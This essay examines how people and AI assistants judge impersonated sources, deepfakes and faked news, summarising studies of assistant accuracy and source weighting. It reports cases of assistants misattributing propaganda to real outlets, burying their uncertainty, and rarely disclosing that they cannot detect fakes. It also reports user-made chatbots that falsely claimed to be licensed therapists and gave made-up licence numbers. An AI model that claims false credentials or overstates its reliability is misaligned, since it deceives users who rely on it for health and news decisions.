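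The Commission accepted a plan from X in July, but *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) mentions only the advertising records and researchers' access to data. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in court, and *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission said it was ready to defend its position there. The fine therefore hasn't settled what the tick may mean in Europe.

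A missing tick has also become hard to interpret. In November 2026 the tick disappeared from the account of New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, after he criticised Musk. IBTimes UK's *NYC Mayor Zohran Mamdani Rants About Elon Musk on X* (2026) describes questions about whether Musk was involved. Whatever the cause, anyone who took the missing tick as a sign of an impostor would have been wrong.

Newer badges verify different things. Agarwal (2026), in *Facebook is getting a free verified badge to help spot real people*, describes a badge that people can get by taking a selfie. It is meant to show that a real person is behind a profile, which is useful against automated accounts. But a real person can still impersonate someone else, so a patient can't use a badge that shows only this to confirm that an account belongs to her doctor.

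### Reading what others say

Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar page to find out what other sites say about its publisher. Researchers developed the method by watching professional fact-checkers, who open new tabs before spending much time on the page itself. Historians and university students rarely do this, although both are used to reading carefully.

The method was designed to test a source's reliability, which creates a problem when the source is an impostor. Someone who sees the fake bulletin and searches for "RTÉ" will learn that RTÉ is a respected national broadcaster, and may then trust the fake more. Searching for "Connolly withdraws" is much more useful because it tests the claim. Teachers who want to protect people from impersonation should therefore specify which search to do.

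*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combines 64 controlled experiments on teaching people to assess sources. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations, so a typical trained person did better than about 66 per cent of untrained people. Lateral reading had the largest effects of the four approaches compared, and training worked better when people practised on the open internet.

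But the results varied a great deal. Fendt and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.33 to 1.17. If effects follow a normal curve, about one new study in seven would find that training made people worse. Training worked better in schools and universities than elsewhere. Pupils in a lesson have time to check and a teacher who expects them to. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* describes a trial across a city's school district in which researchers assigned whole classes to lessons in the method or to a comparison group. The pupils who had the lessons became significantly better at judging websites.

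A 2026 trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults produced weaker results. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* compared training in checking news outlets with training in searching for evidence about a claim. Both led to small improvements in discernment, the ability to tell good information from bad, though some were too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later the untrained group had also improved, and the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the groups. The untrained group may have improved because answering the questions the first time gave them practice.

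The German trial gives some reason to think training can do more than make people suspicious. On average, lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for claims raised trust in trustworthy ones. The researchers found no sign that either backfired. General warnings about deepfakes, by contrast, made people doubt a real clip of Mitt Romney. Teaching people how to settle their doubts seems better than only giving them more. However, the trial measured how people judged outlets and claims, not whether they noticed that somebody had copied an outlet.

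Search results can also mislead a careful reader. Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 3,006 AI "content farms" in March 2026, many of which publish dozens of articles a day. *Business Insider*, *The Guardian* and *Vogue* have also quoted dubious experts whose comments may have come from AI. When several newspapers quote the same expert, they may all have been fooled by the same forger.

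Even people who know how to check may not bother. *Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026) argues that lateral reading and similar strategies require students to overcome their habits, biases and attachment to favourite presenters each time they use them. It recommends helping students change where they get their information. For instance, someone who opens a broadcaster's app each morning has already checked the channel for everything in it, which takes less effort than checking each clip in a feed.

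### What the person copied can do

People whose faces are used in deepfakes can help viewers with the checking by searching for the fakes themselves. In 2026 YouTube made its likeness-detection tool available to anyone. People can use it to find deepfakes of themselves on the site and ask YouTube to remove them, though YouTube may not do so. The tool wouldn't have found the fakes of David Taylor-Robinson that a colleague spotted, because they were on TikTok, which it doesn't search. It also can't find deepfakes in private calls.

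Journalists have particular reason to want such tools. Digiday reports that the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders studied 100 journalists in 27 countries who were targeted with deepfakes between December 2023 and December 2025, 74 per cent of them women. The study covers cases the organisation documented, so it doesn't show how often journalists in general are targeted.

Reporting a fake is sometimes harder than spotting it. When Divya Perumal, the New Zealand eye surgeon, tried to report the false glaucoma advertisement to Meta, the form required the web address of a post. The advertisement had no ordinary post address, so she couldn't complete the report, according to SmarterArticles. She had also contacted the police, the country's online safety agency and two professional bodies. Ireland's Electoral Commission could report the fake bulletin much more easily because it had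 agreed a reporting route with the platforms before the election.

The law gives victims some help, but often only for particular kinds of harm. Pinsent Masons' *Irish presidential deepfake row raises need for better persona protection rights* quotes Jane Bourke, a lawyer at the firm, who describes Irish law as a "patchwork":

- **Defamation** applies if the fake damages the person's reputation.
- **Privacy** applies if the fake intrudes on their private life.
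- **Passing off** applies if the fake falsely implies that they endorse something.
- **Copyright** applies if they own the original footage, which is rare.

None of these protects a person's face and voice as such. A doctor might struggle to use any of them against a fake version of her that gives sensible advice and sells nothing. Bourke calls Ireland's Protection of Voice and Image Bill 2025 a step towards filling this gap.

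Courts can sometimes go further. In October 2026 the Delhi High Court permanently barred social media accounts from using the name, face and voice of the heart surgeon Devi Shetty in fake advertisements for diabetes and blood-pressure cures. SmarterArticles reports that an earlier order required Meta and Google to remove the videos and disclose details of the accounts behind them. Disclosure helps because identifying the forger is usually the hardest step. But few doctors can afford to go to court over every fake, and a forger can open a new account faster than a judge can issue an order.

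Broader likeness rights would also need exceptions. Otherwise, a politician could use them to remove satire, or falsely claim that a genuine recording was a deepfake and demand its removal. A platform that removed everything on request would help people who make such false claims as much as it helped real victims.

### Who should do the checking?

People need to save their checks for messages that ask them to do something risky or hard to undo. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET advised CBS viewers to "trust nothing, verify everything". SmarterArticles objects that this may suit a company's security team but is unreasonable for a chronically ill person looking at a phone late at night.

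Checks also take up the source's time. After the fake interview with Jonathan Shaw about metformin, the Baker Heart and Diabetes Institute in Melbourne had to answer dozens of calls. The callers were right to check, but the institute, not the forger, paid for staff to answer them. If fakes multiply, a small surgery may be unable to answer every worried patient, and calling back will stop working for the people who need it.

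Platforms could do some of this work with much less effort. If Meta checked once that a doctor had approved an advertisement, thousands of viewers wouldn't have to ring the doctor's surgery. But a platform may have little reason to pay for that check while it earns money from the advertisement and others bear the losses. Beth Holland's credit card company, for example, refunded the 300 dollars she spent on the useless cream. Under the AMA's principles, platforms, hospitals and technology suppliers would share responsibility for prevention, and individual doctors shouldn't have to monitor the internet for copies of themselves. This seems fair, since a doctor can't inspect a platform's advertisements before they appear.

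### When there is no time to check

Checking has another cost in an emergency, because a genuine warning may be useless by the time someone has confirmed it. Let p be the chance that an urgent message is genuine, F the loss from obeying a fake, D the extra loss from obeying a genuine message late, and k the effort of checking. If the check is reliable, it is worth making before obeying when:

(1 − p) × F > p × D + k

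Suppose a resident thinks a flood warning is as likely to be fake as genuine, and a needless night away would cost €200. If checking takes ten minutes and negligible effort, the resident should leave without checking when that delay would do more than €200 worth of harm on average in a real flood. Now suppose a bank customer thinks a call about moving €20,000 in savings is also as likely to be fake as genuine. Obeying at once would be justified only if the delay would lose the customer more than €20,000, but the account holds no more than that, so the customer should ring back however urgent the caller sounds.

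False reassurance can be more dangerous than a false alarm. A forged message telling people to stay at home during a real flood could kill them, so residents who can see water rising shouldn't wait for official permission to leave. Evacuees can often check on the way by turning on the car radio.

Checking the channel won't catch an official mistake. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming missile. The alert was authentic but false, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same system. So many people tried to call the emergency services that the lines were overloaded. Because residents can't all call at once to check a warning, officials who want to be believed quickly have to tell the public beforehand where real warnings will appear, and be ready to correct a false one through the same channels within minutes.

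## When an AI assistant is the trusted source

Someone who doubts a news bulletin can ask an AI assistant about it instead of searching several websites. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer in ordinary language, often by searching the web and summarising the pages they find. This takes seconds, so people could check far more of what they see, but they must trust the assistant to choose good sources and report them correctly.

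### Who relies on assistants

About 10 per cent of people get news from an AI assistant each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its international Digital News Report. Only 1 per cent call AI their main source. Results vary with the survey question. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports an Ofcom survey that found twice the Reuters Institute's 10 per cent. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 9 per cent of Americans got news from chatbots often or sometimes and another 16 per cent did so rarely.

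Many more people use assistants for other things than for news. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* cites a Pew survey from June 2026 in which about half of American adults used chatbots and four in ten used them to search for information. The Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* reports that 36 per cent of American teenagers and 46 per cent of Brazilian teenagers used them daily. Someone who never asks an assistant for the news may still ask it where to vote or whether a medicine is safe.

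The Reuters Institute found that 44 per cent of people who use AI assistants trusted news from them, compared with 17 per cent of non-users. Using an assistant may build trust, but people who already trust assistants are more likely to try one. Even among Americans who get news from chatbots, only 24 per cent told Pew that they found it easy to work out what was true. Gallup found that Americans, especially young adults, became less positive about AI in 2026.

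A third of people who use AI assistants for news have also asked one how reliable a news source is. This use ranks highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. For these users, the assistant's judgment partly replaces the outlet's reputation.

Some users check the assistant's own sources. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 4 per cent of all respondents always or often clicked through from an assistant to the original news. Only 9 per cent used assistants for news, so this is roughly four in ten of those users. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, gives a lower figure of one in four ChatGPT users. Both figures rely on what people remember doing, and in both, most users mostly stop at the summary.

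### From question to citation

Suppose a voter asks an assistant whether a leading candidate has withdrawn. An assistant that can search the web typically answers in four steps:

1. It turns the question into one or more searches.
2. It retrieves text from some of the pages that the searches find.
3. A language model writes a summary, using that text and whatever it learned in training.
4. The assistant adds citations, usually a publisher's name and a link.

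A faked source can enter this chain in several ways. The search may return a copy of a newspaper's website, like the ones the Doppelganger operation made of *Bild* and *The Guardian*. A genuine website may have repeated a fake before anyone exposed it. The voter may also upload a forged video and ask the assistant about it.

An assistant can credit a real outlet with something the outlet never published, even when nobody is trying to deceive the reader. The reader then makes the same mistake as a victim of impersonation.

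The summary can also leave out the clues that would have exposed a fake. A reader who visits a cloned newspaper site can notice the odd web address, and viewers of the fake RTÉ bulletin could have noticed the account name. A sentence that begins "RTÉ reports" contains neither clue. Luis Jiménez of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, makes a similar complaint about genuine journalism. In Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), he says AI companies make bylines and editorial principles "invisible to audiences".

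On the other hand, the summary removes the familiar face and voice that made the fake bulletin persuasive. Software can also compare a web address with the real one character by character, which few people bother to do. Whether an assistant does this depends on how its maker built it.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) gives a clear example of an AI assistant repeating an impersonator's false attribution. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated the French magazine *Le Point* and claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. When researchers asked Meta AI about the claim, it answered that it came "from a report by French magazine Le Point". It mentioned that it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end. People who read the answer saw a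 respected magazine named as the source, but didn't see the video, where they might have noticed something wrong.

If people judge an AI assistant's answer by the outlets it cites, as Reeves (2026) argues in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, a false citation would make a false answer more convincing.

### Why the error rates differ so much

The best-known test of assistants on news is the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which grew out of an earlier BBC study. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common problem was sourcing, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31 per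 cent of answers. Major inaccuracies appeared in 20 per cent. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The EBU and BBC found some improvement since the BBC's first study.

The results of a February 2026 study look far more favourable. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes how researchers asked six assistants 2,100 questions about each day's BBC stories over 14 days. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 per cent correctly, Grok 4 95.0 and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7.

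In May 2026 the company Forum AI announced that 90 per cent of AI assistants' answers about American elections were flawed. Its *Introducing NewsBench* covers 12,542 answers from four assistants, judged by experts. An answer counted as flawed if it contained a factual error, leaned clearly towards one party or cited an outlet controlled by a foreign state. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) puts the share with at least one factual error at nearly 36 per cent.

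These results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Stanford's questions were multiple choice and asked for one detail from one article. When the researchers removed the options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points. The EBU and Forum AI judged whole answers, which leave more room for error, and counted poor sourcing as well as false statements. Public broadcasters also compete with assistants for audiences, so they have an interest in the results, although they published their methods.

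An AI assistant is now quite likely to get a simple fact about a well-reported event right, but much less likely to write several paragraphs that contain no errors and credit every source correctly. Its accuracy on simple facts therefore doesn't justify trusting every sentence of a long answer.

### Which sources assistants find

When the assistants in Stanford's study found the right article, they nearly always extracted the right answer. More than 70 per cent of the 1,497 wrong answers came from failing to find relevant material or from using a different source on the same topic.

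This explains why accuracy in Hindi averaged only 79 per cent, while the other five BBC services scored between 89 and 91. The assistants could read Hindi, but often found English pages instead. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors were Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7 per cent, but an assistant found an English industry website that gave 10 to 12 per cent and answered 10. The researchers marked this wrong because it didn't match the BBC, though the BBC's figure isn't necessarily the better one. The problem for users is that the assistant switched sources with little or no warning.

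The assistants also differed in how often they cited the BBC. Grok 4 linked to it in 28.5 per cent of answers, GPT-5 in 0.2 per cent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Stanford HAI attributes this largely to the BBC's restrictions on AI companies that copy its content, which some companies respect more than others. The best way to check whether a broadcaster issued a suspicious bulletin is to look on its website. An assistant that stays off the site can't do that, but it can still check whether other outlets have the story.

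The States United Democracy Center studied nearly 1,000 answers that AI assistants gave to voting questions in the autumn and winter before the 2026 midterms. Fewer than half sent voters to their state's official election website. An answer without that link can still be right, but it is harder for the voter to confirm.

Citations are also less dependable than they look. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, cited by NPR, found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Most of those claims lacked a citation and only a small fraction were fabricated, so many may have been true. In an older test, Columbia University's Tow Center gave assistants extracts from news articles and asked which article each came from. ChatGPT Search was completely right on 28 per cent of 200 extracts and completely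 wrong on 57 per cent, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026).

### Questions that contain the lie

People who have just seen a fake bulletin may ask why a candidate has withdrawn, rather than whether the candidate has. For four days, the Stanford researchers put one false detail into each of their questions about American and Canadian news. Four leading models that had scored between 88 and 96 per cent on ordinary questions scored between 19 per cent (GPT-5) and 70 per cent (Grok 4) on these.

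Noticing the false detail didn't guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 per cent of the false details but answered only 55 per cent of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged 59 per cent, but often found the right facts anyway. The companies have since released newer models, so these scores are out of date as a ranking, but they are still a good reason to ask neutral questions.

Assistants did better with questions of this kind in NPR's July 2026 test. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and asked six assistants about each story both neutrally and in a way that assumed it was true. The assistants debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

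They also left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did. The comparison was generous to the search engines, which passed if just one relevant link on the first page did not repeat the falsehood, whether or not anyone would have clicked on it. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google objected that the questions were rare, which is true, but people are most likely to need help with stories they have only just come across.

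### Imitation news sites

In 2024 NewsGuard tested assistants from ten companies on 19 false stories from a Russian network whose websites posed as local American newspapers. The assistants repeated the stories in 31.75 per cent of answers, sometimes with a warning. But a third of the requests were written as if by a user openly seeking disinformation, so an ordinary reader would probably have seen fewer falsehoods.

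NewsGuard's regular tests show how unstable such figures are. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that assistants repeated false claims 35 per cent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Most of that rise appeared in a single month, because the rate in July was 20 per cent, according to the *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28 per cent in January 2026. That round used only ten claims, so a single claim that most assistants repeat can shift the result by several points.

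Averages also hide large differences between products. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 Claude repeated false claims 10 per cent of the time and Gemini about 17 per cent. Perplexity, which had debunked every claim a year earlier, repeated nearly half.

A site can look like a local news outlet without making a specific false claim. *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (Novaknown, 2026) describes a September 2026 NewsGuard review of 168 answers about American elections from seven assistants. NewsGuard found that 48.2 per cent of the answers cited at least one site that resembled a local newspaper but had ties to a political network. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

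Most of these sites imitate a *type* of trusted source, so they are closer to an invented doctor than to a copy of a real one. Their reports may be accurate, but readers don't know who is behind them, which matters for judging reliability. NewsGuard sells labels that supply this information, so it has a commercial reason to publicise the problem, but anyone can repeat the test by asking the same questions.

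### How language models weigh a source

When two pages disagree, the assistant has to favour one or report the disagreement. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied this choice in 13 models that anyone can download. They took fictional people, buildings and organisations from an existing dataset and changed one detail of each, such as a date of birth. They then gave each model the original and the altered version as two tables. They measured how far naming the sources changed the probability that the model would choose table A:

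preference = P(A | tables with sources named) − P(A | tables alone)

The models generally preferred a government agency to a newspaper, and both to a private person or a social media user. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Most of them seldom chose "Can't be answered", although nothing in the tables showed which answer was correct.

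Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse these preferences. This is the same mistake as counting Goldman's disciples as independent witnesses. Schuster and colleagues used extra training to reduce the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent, while keeping at least 72.5 per cent of the original preferences.

The agencies and newspapers in this experiment were only invented names above a table. Favouring a "Civil Registry" is a reasonable guess about reliability, but the model has no evidence that any registry issued the table. People who trusted the printed name "Oppenheimer" in 1951 were making the same kind of guess, with no evidence that he was the source.

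The models were also fairly old. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Sol. They separated two abilities that are easy to confuse, recognising which source has the better record and acting on it. In their main test, source 1 supports answer A and source 2 supports answer B. The researchers then swap the two sources' records and measure the change in the model's choices:

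effect = P(B | source 2 has the better record) − P(B | source 1 has the better record)

A model that always follows the better record scores 100 percentage points, and one that ignores records scores 0. The table also shows how much the choice depended on whether the reports were independent and on their order.

| Model | Recognised the better record | Effect of the record (points) | Effect of independence (points) | Effect of order (points) |
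|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 | −2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 | −14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 0 | −8 |

All six models could identify the better record almost perfectly, but they differed in how much they relied on it. GPT-5.4 gave records almost no weight and independence the most, while GPT-6 Sol followed the record every time. These cases had no single correct answer, so a low score isn't an error in itself. But a user who asks an assistant which source is more reliable learns little about which source its answer will follow.

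This kind of behaviour can change. When Zhang and colleagues gave two Qwen models an explicit principle for weighing evidence, the effect of the record rose by 39 points in one and 47 in the other. All the models in the table scored 97 to 100 per cent when a trusted record settled the matter.

The names of real sources also influence models. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models' preferences among news outlets strongly affected which stories they selected, and that most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models judged political statements differently depending on which country the writer supposedly came from. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process images have learned to treat some news brands as more credible than others, and warns that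 someone could exploit this to make bad content look sound. An impersonator who copies a trusted outlet may therefore mislead the assistant for much the same reason that they mislead the reader.

### Asking whether a video is real

People often show an assistant a clip and ask if it is genuine. In *AI Fools Itself*, a study for NewsGuard, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested how assistants answer, using 20 false videos made by Sora, OpenAI's video generator. For each video, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, "Is this real?" and "Is this AI-generated?"

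When videos carried Sora's visible watermark, Gemini identified all of them as artificial, while ChatGPT failed to do so 7.5 per cent of the time and Grok 30 per cent. Grok mistook one watermark for the logo of "Sora News", a broadcaster that doesn't exist. Without the watermark, the failure rates were 78 per cent for Gemini, 92.5 per cent for ChatGPT and 95 per cent for Grok. ChatGPT and Gemini also told the researchers that news sources supported a fake video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old.

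An assurance from such a tool is very weak evidence that a clip is genuine. Suppose a viewer thinks a clip is as likely to be fake as genuine, and the assistant always accepts genuine clips. If refusals count as assurances, as they do in the failure rates, Gemini's approval would raise the chance that the clip is genuine from 50 to 56 per cent, and Grok's would raise it to 51 per cent. The study included no genuine videos, so it couldn't measure how often the assistants call genuine videos fake.

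The assistants rarely told users about this weakness. ChatGPT disclosed in 2.5 per cent of tests that it couldn't detect AI-generated content, Gemini in 10 per cent and Grok in 13 per cent. OpenAI confirmed to NewsGuard that ChatGPT lacks the ability. Gemini recognised all five test images from Google's own generator, because Google's tools add an invisible mark that Gemini can check. Checking for that mark can't identify a fake made with another company's software.

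From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters put a neutral question about each claim they were fact-checking to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing their own article. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. Models accepted as genuine a fake council poster and an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window after an accident on a Ryanair flight. One Gemini model made the opposite mistake, labelling real footage of a market fire AI-generated, and repeated it after Full Fact had published its article. Grok had earlier dismissed a genuine video from London's Metropolitan Police as old footage of a different protest. Anyone who wanted to disown a real recording could quote an answer like that.

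Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors it found. It also asked the questions when they were hardest to answer, before its own fact-check was online. OpenAI objected that the reporters had used a developer connection instead of the ordinary app, and had given links to posts instead of the pictures. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims when it retested them. These are fair points about what the public sees today, but Google retested the claims after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact-checks were available.

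### Chatbots that claim to be qualified

Some chatbots claim the authority of a human professional. In April 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that user-made chatbots on Instagram claimed to be licensed therapists and gave made-up licence numbers. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from suggesting that a licensed health professional is providing their advice.

A chatbot like this is an invented expert. It would be impersonating someone only if it used a real therapist's name or licence number. But its claim misleads people about its qualifications and accountability as well as its identity. A therapist's licence is useful evidence because the therapist had to pass an examination to get it and can lose it for harming patients or revealing their secrets. The chatbot has passed no examination and has no licence to lose. A user who believes the claim may reveal things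 they would otherwise keep private and put off seeing someone qualified.

The chatbot's advice could still be good. If it is, its maker could publish test results showing so, and those would be a better reason to trust it than a title it doesn't hold. Goldman included credentials among his five kinds of evidence because novices usually can't assess an expert directly, but researchers can ask a chatbot thousands of questions and count the correct answers.

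### Imitation assistants

Once people trust an AI assistant, attackers have a reason to impersonate it. In May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared, Meta announced that it had blocked more than 1,000 web addresses that used ChatGPT's name or similar themes to spread malware. Someone who installs a fake assistant may give it passwords, medical worries or company documents.

AI assistants are unusually easy to imitate in some respects. They have no face, most write in a similar style, and a copy shows users little more than a logo and a text box. A forger could even connect the copy to a real language model, which would let it give sensible answers to nearly everything. The quality of the answers is therefore poor evidence of who is providing them.

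A forged screenshot of an assistant's answer is harder to check than a fake page from *The Guardian*. Readers can look for the article on the newspaper's website, but an assistant answers each person privately, so there is no public original. Asking the same question again doesn't settle whether the screenshot is real, because the assistant may word its answer differently every time. A link to the conversation on the assistant's own website is much better evidence that the assistant produced the answer, though the answer may still be wrong.

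### The case for relying on an assistant

The strongest reason to check a claim with an assistant is that people often wouldn't check it otherwise. Lateral reading works, but few people leave a video to open four other websites. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he now prefers to start with AI tools when a subject is outside his expertise. He has seen one find a conspiracy theory's only existing correction, which was in Turkish, and summarise it in English.

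Assistants can also supply information about sources that a social media post leaves out. When NPR's researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. A worried patient can also question an assistant repeatedly, at any hour, whereas the Baker Institute had to pay staff to answer calls about a fake interview with one of its doctors. Caulfield recommends asking at least twice, because an assistant told to look at the evidence again usually gives a better answer.

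An AI assistant can't help as much with private communication, because no website shows whether a bank has just phoned a particular customer. The most useful thing the assistant can do is tell the customer to hang up and ring the number on their card.

### The case against

AI assistants tend to share sources, so they also tend to make the same mistakes. Full Fact lists 33 errors that assistants made before its articles appeared, and in 12 of them products from at least two companies gave the same wrong answer. ChatGPT, Grok and two Gemini models all accepted an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real one from the Artemis II Moon mission.

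This makes a second opinion less valuable than it seems. Suppose an assistant confirms 90 per cent of true stories and 10 per cent of false ones, so its confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the surprise withdrawal initially had a 1 per cent chance of being true, one confirmation raises that to 8 per cent. A second assistant that makes its mistakes independently would raise it to 45 per cent. But if the second assistant repeats 60 per cent of the first one's mistakes, perhaps because both have read the same forged page, the probability reaches only 12 per cent. The user would learn more by checking the broadcaster's website.

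A widely used assistant can also spread a false claim beyond the people who saw the original fake. The fake RTÉ bulletin reached people who came across it on Facebook and elsewhere, but an assistant that accepted it could mislead anyone who asked about the election. Corrections can spread just as widely. Every model that had accepted the fake Ryanair picture gave the right answer after Full Fact's article appeared. The first few hours are the most dangerous, and Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich has found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

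Finally, people may trust an answer because it reads well. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that many of the wrong answers in Forum AI's study were more misleading because they sounded confident. Goldman warned that human experts can buy polish. It takes them at least some practice, but a language model writes equally smoothly whether it is right or wrong, so readers can't judge its accuracy by how well it writes.

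### When trust would be warranted

An assistant deserves trust on a subject when people know how accurate it is there. An overall score isn't enough, as the gap between Hindi and the other languages showed. Testing by subject is practical, but the results go out of date whenever a company changes the model. Full Fact says outsiders also can't tell which version people are using in an app. Full Fact is developing a public benchmark because no independent body systematically checks these services. Until one does, users mostly depend on tests by companies that make assistants, sell ratings or compete with assistants for readers.

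Users also need to see where each claim came from, so a link attached to the sentence it supports is more useful than one at the end of a paragraph. It would help even more if the answer distinguished "RTÉ's website reports this" from "another site says that RTÉ reported this", since only the first is good evidence that the message is authentic. An assistant could also read a file's Content Credentials, which few people will open themselves.

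Some companies restrict or label the sources instead. Pew reports that NewsGuard is launching a chatbot that uses only outlets the company has rated as reliable. If the list identifies outlets by web address, it will exclude a cloned newspaper site, however convincing the copy. But it will also exclude honest outlets that haven't been rated, and an approved outlet can still be fooled by a fake.

An assistant should admit uncertainty where the reader will see it. Meta AI wrote in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it couldn't confirm the story about Ukrainian soldiers, a statement that would have been far more useful at the top. Warnings must also be selective, appearing more often on answers that turn out to be wrong than on correct ones. Attaching the same caution to every answer could make people doubt true ones, as general warnings about deepfakes made people doubt real videos.

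The user also has to reach the real assistant, by opening the maker's own app or typing its address rather than following an advertisement. But even a real assistant can give wrong information about the organisation it represents. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's own website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate him.
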